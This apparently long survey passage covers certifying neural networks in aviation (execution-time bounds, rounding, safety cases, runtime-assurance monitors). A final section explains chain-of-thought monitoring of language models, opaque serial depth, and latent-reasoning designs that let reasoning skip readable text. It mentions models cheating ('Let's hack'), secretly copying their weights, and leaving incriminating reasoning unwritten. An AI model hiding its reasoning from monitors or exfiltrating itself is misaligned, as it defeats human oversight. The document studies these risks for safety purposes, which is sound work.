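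To prove the C code correct, the students used the inductive invariant that after k passes through the loop, the first k outputs are right. At one milestone the checking tool had proved 282 of the 298 conditions for Clip, and the final presentation reports complete proofs for Clip and two other operators. Sá and colleagues also proved all 325 conditions for the chain of operators that makes up LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. These conditions ensure that the chain never accesses memory out of bounds and that shapes match from layer to layer, but they don't cover the convolution arithmetic or rounding effects.

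A whole graph also needs a definition. In the small network with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), a program can compute h1 and h2 in either order. Critical Software describes a formal definition of ONNX graphs that allows different orders of execution, and an implementation that uses one of these orders and provably gives the right result. Engineers could check a faster program against such a verified one by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

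### Loops inside an acyclic graph

ONNX graphs cannot contain cycles, but they can still contain loops. Since version 1.3, ONNX has included the operators If, Loop and Scan, which can contain subgraphs. ONNX's *Loop* explains that the number of repetitions can be a constant or a value supplied at run time, and that the loop can also stop when a computed condition is met. The whole loop appears as a single node in the outer graph, so a reviewer who checks only that the outer graph is acyclic could accept a network whose running time has no limit.

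Input shapes can also vary. An ONNX file must give the number of dimensions of each model input, but the size of a dimension can be given as a name, such as N, whose value is known only at run time. ONNX's *Semantics of Shape Annotations* notes that programs rely on known shapes to plan memory use in advance.

SONNX's overview of its verified operators and Critical Software's account give no rule for loops, branches or variable shapes, but certification requirements suggest what such a rule would have to achieve. Gauffriau and colleagues explain that engineers must be able to assess the longest possible running time, so they expect the memory, the assignment of work to hardware and the order of operations to be fixed beforehand. A loop with a constant number of passes can meet these conditions because engineers can unroll it. A branch could be acceptable if the analysis always assumes the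 slower path, and a variable size could be acceptable if it has a maximum.

### Counting the operations

The worst-case execution time (WCET) is a guaranteed limit on how long a program can run on a particular processor, whatever its input. Engineers determine it with analysis tools such as OTAWA, which examine the program together with a model of the processor, because timed runs may not include the slowest possible one. These tools need a maximum number of iterations for every loop.

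For a fully connected network, that number follows from the sizes of the layers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 nodes and five outputs, so one run requires:

- 5 × 50 = 250 multiplications to enter the first hidden layer
- 5 × 50 × 50 = 12,500 between the hidden layers
- 50 × 5 = 250 to reach the outputs

The network performs 13,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, regardless of the encounter. If the processor never takes more than 20 nanoseconds for each pair of operations, this arithmetic takes at most 0.26 milliseconds. The ReLUs and data transfers take extra time, but their number is also fixed.

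Suppose a designer keeps only one of the 50 × 50 layers and repeats it until its output stops changing. With k passes, the network needs 500 + 2,500k multiplications. That is 13,000 for five passes, as before, but 3,000 for one pass and about 2.5 million for a thousand. Without a limit on k, the program has no WCET.

The designer could cap the loop at 20 passes. The aircraft's computer would then have to reserve time for the maximum of 50,500 multiplications at every decision. If the loop usually stops after five passes, the average running time falls, but the reserved time doesn't. The loop might also reach the cap before its output settles, so the safety evidence has to cover that case too.

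A contraction proof can show how many passes are enough. If every pass at least halves the distance to the final answer, and that distance is at most 1 at the start, ten passes reduce it to less than 0.001. The designer can then run exactly ten passes every time, which makes the graph fixed again.

### Code generators for certification

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that converts trained feed-forward networks into C code. The tool is designed so that reviewers can trace the code back to the model and compute the code's worst-case execution time with OTAWA. The original version uses a single processor core, so larger networks may take too long to run.

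*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle et al., 2026) divides a neural network's computation among several cores. Each layer is a task with its own worst-case execution time, and each arrow in the graph is a possible delay for sending data between cores. Before the code is generated, a program assigns each task a core and a start time. In one example, the second core can start its next task at time 1 instead of time 2 if it recomputes a result itself rather than waiting for it from the first core.

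Finding the best schedule is NP-complete, but this only adds time during development, because the schedule never changes in flight. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues' exact method can handle several hundred tasks, which they consider more than enough for the largest models they expect, unless engineers split the layers into smaller pieces. The approach requires an acyclic graph with known running times. One weakness is that cores slow each other down when they use the shared memory at the same time. The researchers don't analyse this effect in detail, but add a margin to every worst-case execution time (WCET) to account for it.

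Such tools offer less support for networks with memory. An abstract in DATE's *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, a 2026 workshop programme, reports that existing tools for embedded systems don't readily cover recurrent networks or networks that choose between branches. Valot and colleagues considered open-source generators for an LSTM that estimates a helicopter's weight, but none supported it, so they rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a design tool with its own C generator.

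But this LSTM reads a window of exactly 16 samples, so it runs a fixed number of steps and its WCET should be no harder to define than a feed-forward network's. The obstacle in this case was the available tools, not the LSTM's memory.

### How close the two models must be

Flight code rarely reproduces the trained model's outputs exactly, because computers round numbers. Valot and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of detail in describing a model. The first gives only the mathematics, and the second adds the number formats. The third adds the order of every operation, which affects rounding, and the fourth adds how the compiler and processor carry out each operation.

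The fourth level matters because some processors can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate instructions, the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, so the answer is 0. With the combined instruction, the answer is 0.0001. An optimising compiler may choose either. Valot and colleagues switched optimisation off, which avoids some of these changes but usually makes the program slower.

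Matching all four levels would give identical outputs, but engineers would have to reproduce the inner workings of a particular version of the training software, and sometimes they can't find out how it works. Gauffriau and colleagues could not determine which convolution algorithm PyTorch used, and suspect it chooses the fastest one by an undocumented rule. Over 100 random inputs, the outputs of their own code differed from PyTorch's by an average of only 0.0000001.

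Valot and colleagues propose allowing the flight code's output to differ slightly from the trained model's, and they calculate the limit. The designers of the weight estimator required its largest error to be at most 1.0, and the trained model's largest error on the test data was 0.55. The flight code can therefore differ from the trained model by about 0.44 and still meet the requirement. They repeated this calculation for seven other measures of accuracy. The strictest measure allowed a difference of 0.008, so they used that as the limit. The table shows the largest difference they found with each number format. The first row is for C code on an embedded processor, and the others are for simulations on a server.

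| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| bfloat16 (16 bits, lower precision) | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

In the first row, the difference is more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. ACETONE and another generator, onnx2c, gave equally small differences on a feed-forward network that estimates the loads on an aircraft.

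These figures come from test samples (4,288 for the weight estimator), so a larger difference could occur on some other input. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the limit to future work. Such a proof would let engineers apply a verifier's result about the trained model to the flight code. For example, if an output of the trained model never exceeds 0.99 and the flight code never differs from it by more than 0.001, the flight code's output never exceeds 0.991.

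### Fixed graphs on unpredictable hardware

A fixed graph does not guarantee a steady running time. Gauffriau and colleagues ran a small convolutional network on an NVIDIA chip with a graphics processor (GPU). The code had a fixed schedule, no branches and no loops that depended on the data. Over ten runs, the first convolution took between 322.7 and 326.7 microseconds, but the whole network took between 16.3 and 54.0 milliseconds. Since the program did the same work each time, they attribute the variation to the hardware. They regard NVIDIA's GPUs as black boxes for which nobody can guarantee a worst-case execution time (WCET).

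This is one reason Aït-Aïssa and colleagues use ordinary processor cores. They judge that aviation is not yet ready to fly dedicated accelerators, and they offer their method as a quick solution for small and medium-sized networks. A large vision network may be too slow without a GPU even if its graph is acyclic, in which case engineers can't guarantee its timing from the operation count alone.

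## Safety arguments that rest on the architecture

Operation counts, proofs and test results are all evidence, but none of them alone shows that an aircraft is safe. Engineers connect them in a safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) cites a common definition of this as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment.

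### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also records the assumptions behind the reasoning. For example, an argument that an ACAS Xu network always answers within 1 millisecond could rest on these points:

- The arithmetic takes at most 0.26 milliseconds. The evidence is the operation count from the computation graph and an analysis of the processor.
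- Everything else in the run takes at most 0.5 milliseconds. The evidence is an analysis of the code.
- No other program delays this one. This is an assumption, which someone must justify elsewhere.

A reviewer can check the operation count from the architecture alone, without running the network or trusting the people who trained it. A simple program can also check that the graph has no cycles. It deletes every node that no arrow enters, along with the arrows leaving that node, and repeats. If this deletes the whole graph, there is no cycle. The program must also look inside individual nodes, because ONNX allows a single node to contain a loop. To confirm that the weights are frozen, the reviewer can compare the onboard file with the approved one and check that no onboard code changes it.

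Premises about a network's architecture are easier to settle than most other premises about the network. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether the training data represent every runway an airline uses.

### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

In the early 2000s, networks in safety-related systems usually only gave advice, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for trusting them with more. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), set out what such an argument would have to show. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which draws an argument as a diagram of goals, strategies and context. Their top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function. Four goals support it:

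- **Correct function:** the network computes the intended function, or a part of it that engineers can show is safe.
- **Repeatable behaviour:** the network's behaviour is predictable, and learning something new doesn't spoil answers that were right before.
- **Fault tolerance:** the network copes with inputs outside the specified set. Kurd and Kelly treat this goal as optional, depending on the application.
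- **No hazardous outputs:** the network never produces an output outside a specified set or function, whatever its input.

Freezing the weights makes a network's behaviour much more repeatable. Kurd and Kelly mention allowing learning only before deployment as a typical restriction, and point out that it makes the safety argument easier to maintain but removes the network's ability to adapt.

They consider correct function harder to establish. In their view, studying only how outputs respond to inputs leaves the network a black box, so they want analysts to be able to connect its neurons and weights to a meaningful description of what it does.

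A program that limits a neural network's outputs can help prevent hazardous ones only if the same outputs are hazardous in every situation. A strong left turn is always a permitted ACAS Xu advisory, but it is dangerous when the intruder is on the left.

### A network people can read as rules

Kurd and Kelly then designed a network to fit the safety argument. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007) describes a constrained network whose behaviour analysts can express in meaningful terms. The network represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules, which can apply partly or fully, and engineers derive its constraints from a hazard analysis. Kurd and Kelly had already applied the network to a jet engine in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005).

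A simplified engine controller shows how this can work. One rule sets the fuel flow to 10 units when the engine speed is low, and another sets it to 4 when the speed is high. At a speed that counts as 25% low and 75% high, the controller takes a weighted average: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5. Each constraint on this controller supports one of the four goals:

| Constraint | Goal it supports | Reason |
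|---|---|---|
| The network consists of readable rules | Correct function | An engineer can compare each rule with the intended behaviour |
| Learning can move a rule's fuel flow by at most 1 unit | Repeatable behaviour | Later outputs stay close to the approved ones |
| Each rule covers a stated range of speeds | Fault tolerance | Software can detect a speed that no rule covers |
| Every rule's fuel flow stays between 3 and 11 units | No hazardous outputs | A weighted average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages |

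This controller can still learn, but only within its limits. If a worn engine needs 6 units at high speed and the limit there is 5, the controller can't learn to supply enough. Readable rules also become impractical with many inputs. If designers divide each input into three ranges and write a rule for every combination, five inputs need 243 rules, and 128 inputs need about 10^61.

### The overarching properties

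A working group sponsored by the FAA took a more general approach. It condensed the aims of existing aviation standards into three "overarching properties", which could apply to new technologies that those standards don't fit. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the definitions, which come down to this:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what the stakeholders need.
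- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The properties don't prescribe an architecture or a development method. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that they are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, and list case studies in which engineers turned the properties into specific arguments. Both points seem right, since the properties give an argument its structure but engineers still have to supply the details.

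### Aligning an aircraft with the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. Failure could be catastrophic, so the paper assumes DAL A, two levels above the cap in the draft industry standard. The FAA sponsored the work, but it isn't FAA policy.

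The aircraft has three cameras, each connected to a separate unit. Each unit has an input filter and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The network is tiny, needing 2,256 multiplications for each photograph. Conventional software first reduces the photograph to 128 brightness values, which then pass through layers of 16, 8 and 8 nodes to the two outputs. The network was kept simple so that it could be analysed with Marabou, the verifier that Jacoby and colleagues used for recurrent networks.

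Paul and colleagues' argument has one branch for each property. The table reconstructs its premises from their explanation.

| Property | What engineers must show | What the premise concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable | requirements |
| Intent | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples | data |
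| Intent | The network operates only within its intended scope | input filter |
| Correctness | The training process meets its conditions | network |
| Correctness | A separate set of qualification data represents the operating conditions | data |
| Correctness | The trained network and its onboard version meet the requirements on those data | network |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every way the unit could contribute to an unacceptable effect | unit and surrounding system |
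| Innocuity | A requirement on the unit or on the flight management system deals with each of these | unit and surrounding system |

Innocuity has to be argued indirectly, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements and identify which weights are unnecessary. Paul and colleagues reason that if the assessment finds every dangerous behaviour, and a requirement deals with each, nothing left in the network can cause an unacceptable effect. The argument therefore depends on the assessment being complete, which they acknowledge is hard to prove.

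They also assume that engineers will separately verify the software that prepares the images and the flight management system that uses the results. The image software must work the same way during development, qualification and flight, or the evidence about the network may no longer apply.

The generic design requires a network trained before deployment. The network doesn't have to be feed-forward, but one with memory would need to be tested on sequences of images.

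### Where architecture helps, and where it doesn't

One part of the runway argument that a fixed graph could strengthen is timing. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. An aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second covers 50 metres in those ten cycles if each takes a tenth of a second, and 500 metres if each takes a second. Engineers therefore need a firm limit on cycle length, and the graph's operation count helps to provide one.

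The other is sensitivity to noise or distortion, which Paul and colleagues address by requiring training data that include all known variations of the input except deliberate attacks. A proven Lipschitz limit would support a stronger claim about small changes to the input, whether or not they are known, but would help less with glare or a missing centre line.

No architecture would have made the training data adequate. Paul and colleagues report results for five networks, four trained on images from one time of day or type of weather and one trained on all the images. The network trained on afternoon images had a mean squared error of 3.3 on afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. The network trained on all the images had errors between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. A reviewer could not have predicted these differences from the computation graph alone.

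Even the larger dataset is narrow. All its images come from a flight simulator, with one aircraft model on one runway and a camera on the right wing. The proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing, which see the runway from different positions. Engineers would need more data, or a good reason to think these differences don't matter.

The architecture can't correct the requirements either. The report's example requirements call for the network to output the aircraft's angle to the centre line but not its distance from it, and they don't specify how accurate the angle must be. A network could meet these requirements and still let the aircraft roll along the edge of the runway.

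An earlier study in the same research programme applied the properties to a lower-stakes battery monitor. According to Daw and Holloway, it established Innocuity but couldn't fully establish Intent or Correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. Engineers using AMLAS, a widely used method for building safety arguments about machine learning, also argue separately about the data, as *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) explains.

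Having three units doesn't solve the data problem. If all three networks learn from similar images, an unusual marking could cause the same error in all three. Their estimates would then agree, and the system would report no failure. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such shared faults are common in learned components and recommends combining different algorithms or sensors.

### A monitor and a backup instead

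Run-time assurance leaves the network unrestricted and limits what it can do to the vehicle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the usual design, called Simplex: a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge. This safety argument rests on the architecture of the whole system rather than that of the network. Its key premise is that the network's commands can reach the controls only through the monitor's switch, which a reviewer can check on a wiring diagram.

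At its best, this approach avoids most of the difficulties of verifying networks. The controller can have memory or billions of weights, or even keep learning, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it makes decisions. Hobbs (2023) presents the approach as a way to keep a system safe whether or not anyone can fully verify its main controller. Developers may also be able to improve the network without repeating the safety proof, whereas Reluplex's proofs applied only to the exact weights it examined. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) reports that an industry standard for drones aims to let such functions evolve without recertification of the vehicle.

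Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a proof assistant to establish what engineers must show. The system stays safe for a flight of any length if the following hold:

1. It starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition is true or the backup can safely take over.
2. From any safe state, it stays safe until the next check, whatever the untrusted controller does. If the monitor's condition has become false by then, the backup can still safely take over.
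3. Once the backup takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it is in charge.

This approach has been applied to a drone that follows another drone. The controller is a black box, except that it keeps the follower's speed within fixed limits. Suppose the drones must stay 5 metres apart, and the follower can close in at up to 10 metres per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks once a second, the follower can close in by 10 metres before the next check and another 25 while braking, so the backup must take over when the drones are 40 metres apart. With ten checks a second, 31 metres is enough.

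The formula printed in the paper gives a gap of 29 metres for one check a second. A follower 30 metres behind would then keep going until the next check and hit the leader while braking. The formula also allows a smaller gap when checks are less frequent, so it probably contains an error. The machine-checked version may be correct, but a reviewer would have to compare the two before using either. Run-time assurance makes the proof much simpler, but it can still fail if the switching rule contains an error.

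Cofer demonstrated the approach by steering an aircraft on the ground with a network that finds the centre line in camera images, a task close to Paul and colleagues'. The monitors used satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and could order the aircraft to slow down or stop. Cofer deliberately trained the network badly, for example by using only morning images, and then tested it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, compensating for the poor training data, which no restriction on the network's graph could have done.

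### When the monitor fails

A monitor can only act on what it can measure. If satellite navigation places the aircraft 5 metres from its true position, a monitor that relies on it may let the aircraft leave the runway. Cofer's design reduces this risk by switching to the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence, but this depends on the confidence estimates being right.

The backup controller must also be able to reach a safe state. An aircraft taxiing slowly can stop, but one that has just landed still needs steering while it brakes. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and the set of states from which it can avoid a collision can be difficult to calculate. Switching to the backup early makes its task easier but makes less use of the better controller. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes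 existing designs as overly cautious and notes that some can still, in principle, allow safety violations. Caution can also create hazards, since an aircraft that stops unnecessarily on a runway blocks it for others.

Returning control to the network requires its own proof. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) notes that the traditional design avoids the need for one by leaving the backup in charge permanently, so a single false alarm would remove the network from control for good. Slagel and colleagues add a rule for switching back, with a separate condition that the monitor checks.

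The monitor must also meet its own deadline. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method for calculating, while a vehicle is moving, the region from which a controller can recover. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 in the worst case observed. Both fit easily within the 50-millisecond control period, but the paper calls for an investigation of the discrepancy, and a safety argument would need a proven maximum. Some designs also need the network to produce its output on time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) assumes that each proposed command reaches the monitor within set time limits, which is easier to guarantee for a network with a fixed graph.

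Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They probably can when the network's task is to keep an aircraft on a runway, because position and speed are enough to determine whether the aircraft is in danger. A network that detects people or obstacles is much harder to monitor. To catch a missed person, the monitor must detect that person itself, which may require another neural network. Engineers then have to verify the monitor's network, so a restricted architecture becomes useful again.

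## Language models and the limit on unwritten reasoning

The winning verifier in the 2026 competition struggled even with small vision transformers. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are far bigger, with billions of weights. Nobody can prove how such a model will behave on every input, and nobody has defined "harmful plan" precisely enough for a verifier to check for one.

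The architecture of most language models limits how much step-by-step reasoning they can do before they have to write something down. If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than that, some of it should appear in text that people or software can read.

### Why the text is a bottleneck

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers. To choose the next token, a transformer passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. Attention lets the calculation for the newest token also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. The model chooses a token from the top layer's output, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

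The computation graph for one token has no cycles. The only path from the top layer back to the bottom is through the chosen token, which becomes input to the next step. The numbers computed for earlier tokens stay in memory, but only layers above the one that produced them can use them. For example, a result from layer 20 can feed layer 21 for a later token, but not layer 5. If the model chooses from 262,144 possible tokens, each choice carries at most 18 bits, while a top-layer output of 1,152 16-bit numbers holds about 18,000 bits.

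Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag suspicious behaviour for people to review or block. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, set out why such monitoring might work. The paper brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

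1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, require a lot of planning.
2. This planning is serial, meaning that later steps need the results of earlier ones.
3. A transformer can do only a limited number of serial steps per token, so long planning must store intermediate results in the chain of thought.
4. People can understand the chain of thought, because the model learned from human writing and tends to use words as people do.
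5. The understandable part reveals enough for a monitor to notice the harm.

Only premise 3 is about architecture. A reviewer can check it from the computation graph, just as they can count the operations in an ACAS Xu network. The other premises depend on the task, the training and the monitor. Korbak and colleagues say that premise 5 is not guaranteed, because a model could write down harmless reasoning and leave the incriminating part unwritten.

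Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between what a model must write down and what it tends to write down. Models caught cheating have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, perhaps without needing to. Monitoring can exploit this habit, but a model could lose it through training. They consider it unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from habit. The architecture can only help where a model needs to write its reasoning down.

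### Opaque serial depth

Counting a transformer's layers gives a rough idea of how much it can work out before it writes the next token, but people disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, based on circuits.

A circuit is an acyclic graph of simple operations called gates. Here, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as the ReLU to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output.

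Depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds, for a depth of 10. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently. One of these is planning in Markov decision processes, the type of model engineers used to compute the ACAS X advisories.

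The depth of a function f is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f using a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this size limit, a huge lookup table could make almost any network seem shallow.

In a language model, the analyst marks certain nodes as interpretable, usually all the tokens. Each marked node is a function of the marked nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions, so it measures the longest computation between one marked node and the next.

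Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate one as follows:

1. Start at a marked node and work backwards through the graph.
2. At each node, take the depth of its own operation and add the largest depth found among the nodes that feed it.
3. Stop whenever the search reaches another marked node.
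4. Repeat for every marked node and keep the largest result.

An operation such as a sum over n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because it can proceed in pairs.

The worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, whereas doubling the number of hidden layers would raise it to 17.

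Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code. In the table, T is the number of tokens, and both bounds are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Formula | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
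| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to the largest model's bound.

The program's bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. For example, it may add a constant as a separate step when the constant could be included in an existing sum. But the program takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours.

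The program also works on a design that nobody has trained yet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active per token, and a depth of 4,096. They suggest that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth than ordinary models with a similar number of active weights, but this one also had only 28 layers, which could explain much of the difference.

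### Designs that let reasoning skip the text

The limit holds only if no unread path runs from the top of the stack back to the bottom, or from token to token within a layer, and some designs add such a path. The table shows how opaque serial depth grows according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where L is the number of layers, D the number of values in each internal state, T the number of tokens and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps. The last column gives rough values for L = 60, D = 8,192, T = 131,072 and K = 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

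| Design | Growth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L·(log T + log D) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (L + T)·log D | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought | L·K·(log T + log D) | 1.8 million |
| Opaque memory kept between conversations | no limit from L, T and D | none |

In a model with recurrent layers, an unread state passes from each token to the next, so the longest path grows with the length of the text. Opaque memory can lengthen the path further, because in each new conversation the model can read a stored state, work on it and store it again. Memory kept as readable notes does not have this effect.

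A latent chain of thought replaces written reasoning with internal states. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design, COCONUT, which was built on GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. After reading a question, the model enters a latent mode, in which it feeds the top layer's output back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this a set number of times, then returns to ordinary text.

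In the first stage of training, the model learns to produce every step of a written solution. Each later stage replaces one more of these steps, starting from the first, with one or more latent steps. The training rewards the model only for correctly predicting the remaining text, so the latent steps don't have to represent the sentences they replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested the model on logic puzzles that required finding a path through a network of statements. Accuracy rose as more of the reasoning became latent, and the model beat a version trained to write out its steps. That version often committed to a wrong path early and then invented a connection to finish it. A latent step could represent several possible next moves at once, which let the model delay the choice. This helps accuracy, but a monitor that reads only text cannot detect the alternatives. The puzzles needed at most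 six steps, so the experiment shows little about how well the method would work on long tasks.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the text and adds a second channel. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine each chosen token with the top layer's previous output and use the result as the next input. This adds less than 1% to the work of producing a token. They trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, one of these models solved 70.7% of a set of school mathematics problems with the feedback on and 68.1% with it off. An ordinary transformer trained on the same number of tokens solved 68.4%, although it used only about two thirds as much computation in training.

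Before the instruction training, the models often wrote shorter reasoning when the feedback was on, as Wang and colleagues had predicted, because the model can carry intermediate results forward without writing them down. The effect was weaker after the instruction training. Wang and colleagues suspect the training examples, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again.

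Wang and colleagues point out that their design does not increase the total serial depth of a long answer. An ordinary transformer with a depth of 4,490 per token also does about 4.5 million serial steps over 1,000 tokens. But it can do at most 4,490 of those steps between one token and the next, because information returns to the bottom of the stack only through the tokens. With the added channel, a single path can run through all 4.5 million steps without passing through a token. The model still produces ordinary text, so a reader might not notice the difference.

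The feedback can also make the model unstable, a familiar problem in recurrent networks. When Wang and colleagues trained with at most two passes of feedback, the model became unstable over longer runs. Using three passes for just 3% of the training batches kept it stable, and in one test it remained stable for 1,000 passes. They cannot fully explain why, and they have no proof of contraction like the one for a REN.

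### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

This calculation depends on which nodes the analyst marks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a node to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering whether training pushed the node towards human language. They acknowledge that both take judgement.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control. They call a node "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

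- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
- Developers haven't added outputs that lack a meaning from that first training. Markers with a set meaning, such as the end of a text, are allowed.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data.
- Training doesn't adjust the weights by passing gradients back through the node, as it does inside a network.

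COCONUT violates the limit on unwritten reasoning because its latent steps can be any list of numbers. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens, or one that receives a blend of several words as a single input, also violates it.

The third condition closes a loophole. Researchers can train one network to describe another's internal state in words, accurately enough that a third network can reconstruct the state. A developer could insert this translation between reasoning steps and claim that everything passes through text. But the words might be an arbitrary code for the internal state, in which case the system would work like COCONUT.

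The rule is also permissive in counting tokens as readable even if ordinary training turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a company can calculate the depth before training, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. They also expect illegible reasoning to be easier to fix in a model with low depth. The measure therefore shows only whether reasoning must pass through tokens, and developers need another way to check whether people can understand those tokens.

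Their circuits also have more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Two inputs multiplied by fixed weights, added together and passed through a ReLU take three layers of gates under the earlier rules but only one here. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the internal state, S the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The formula assumes typical proportions inside each layer, and attention to the whole text.

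For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, log₂ of the width is 13 and log₂ of the text length is 17. Each layer therefore adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds 60, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. If the same model took 1,000 latent steps, its depth would be about 5.2 million.

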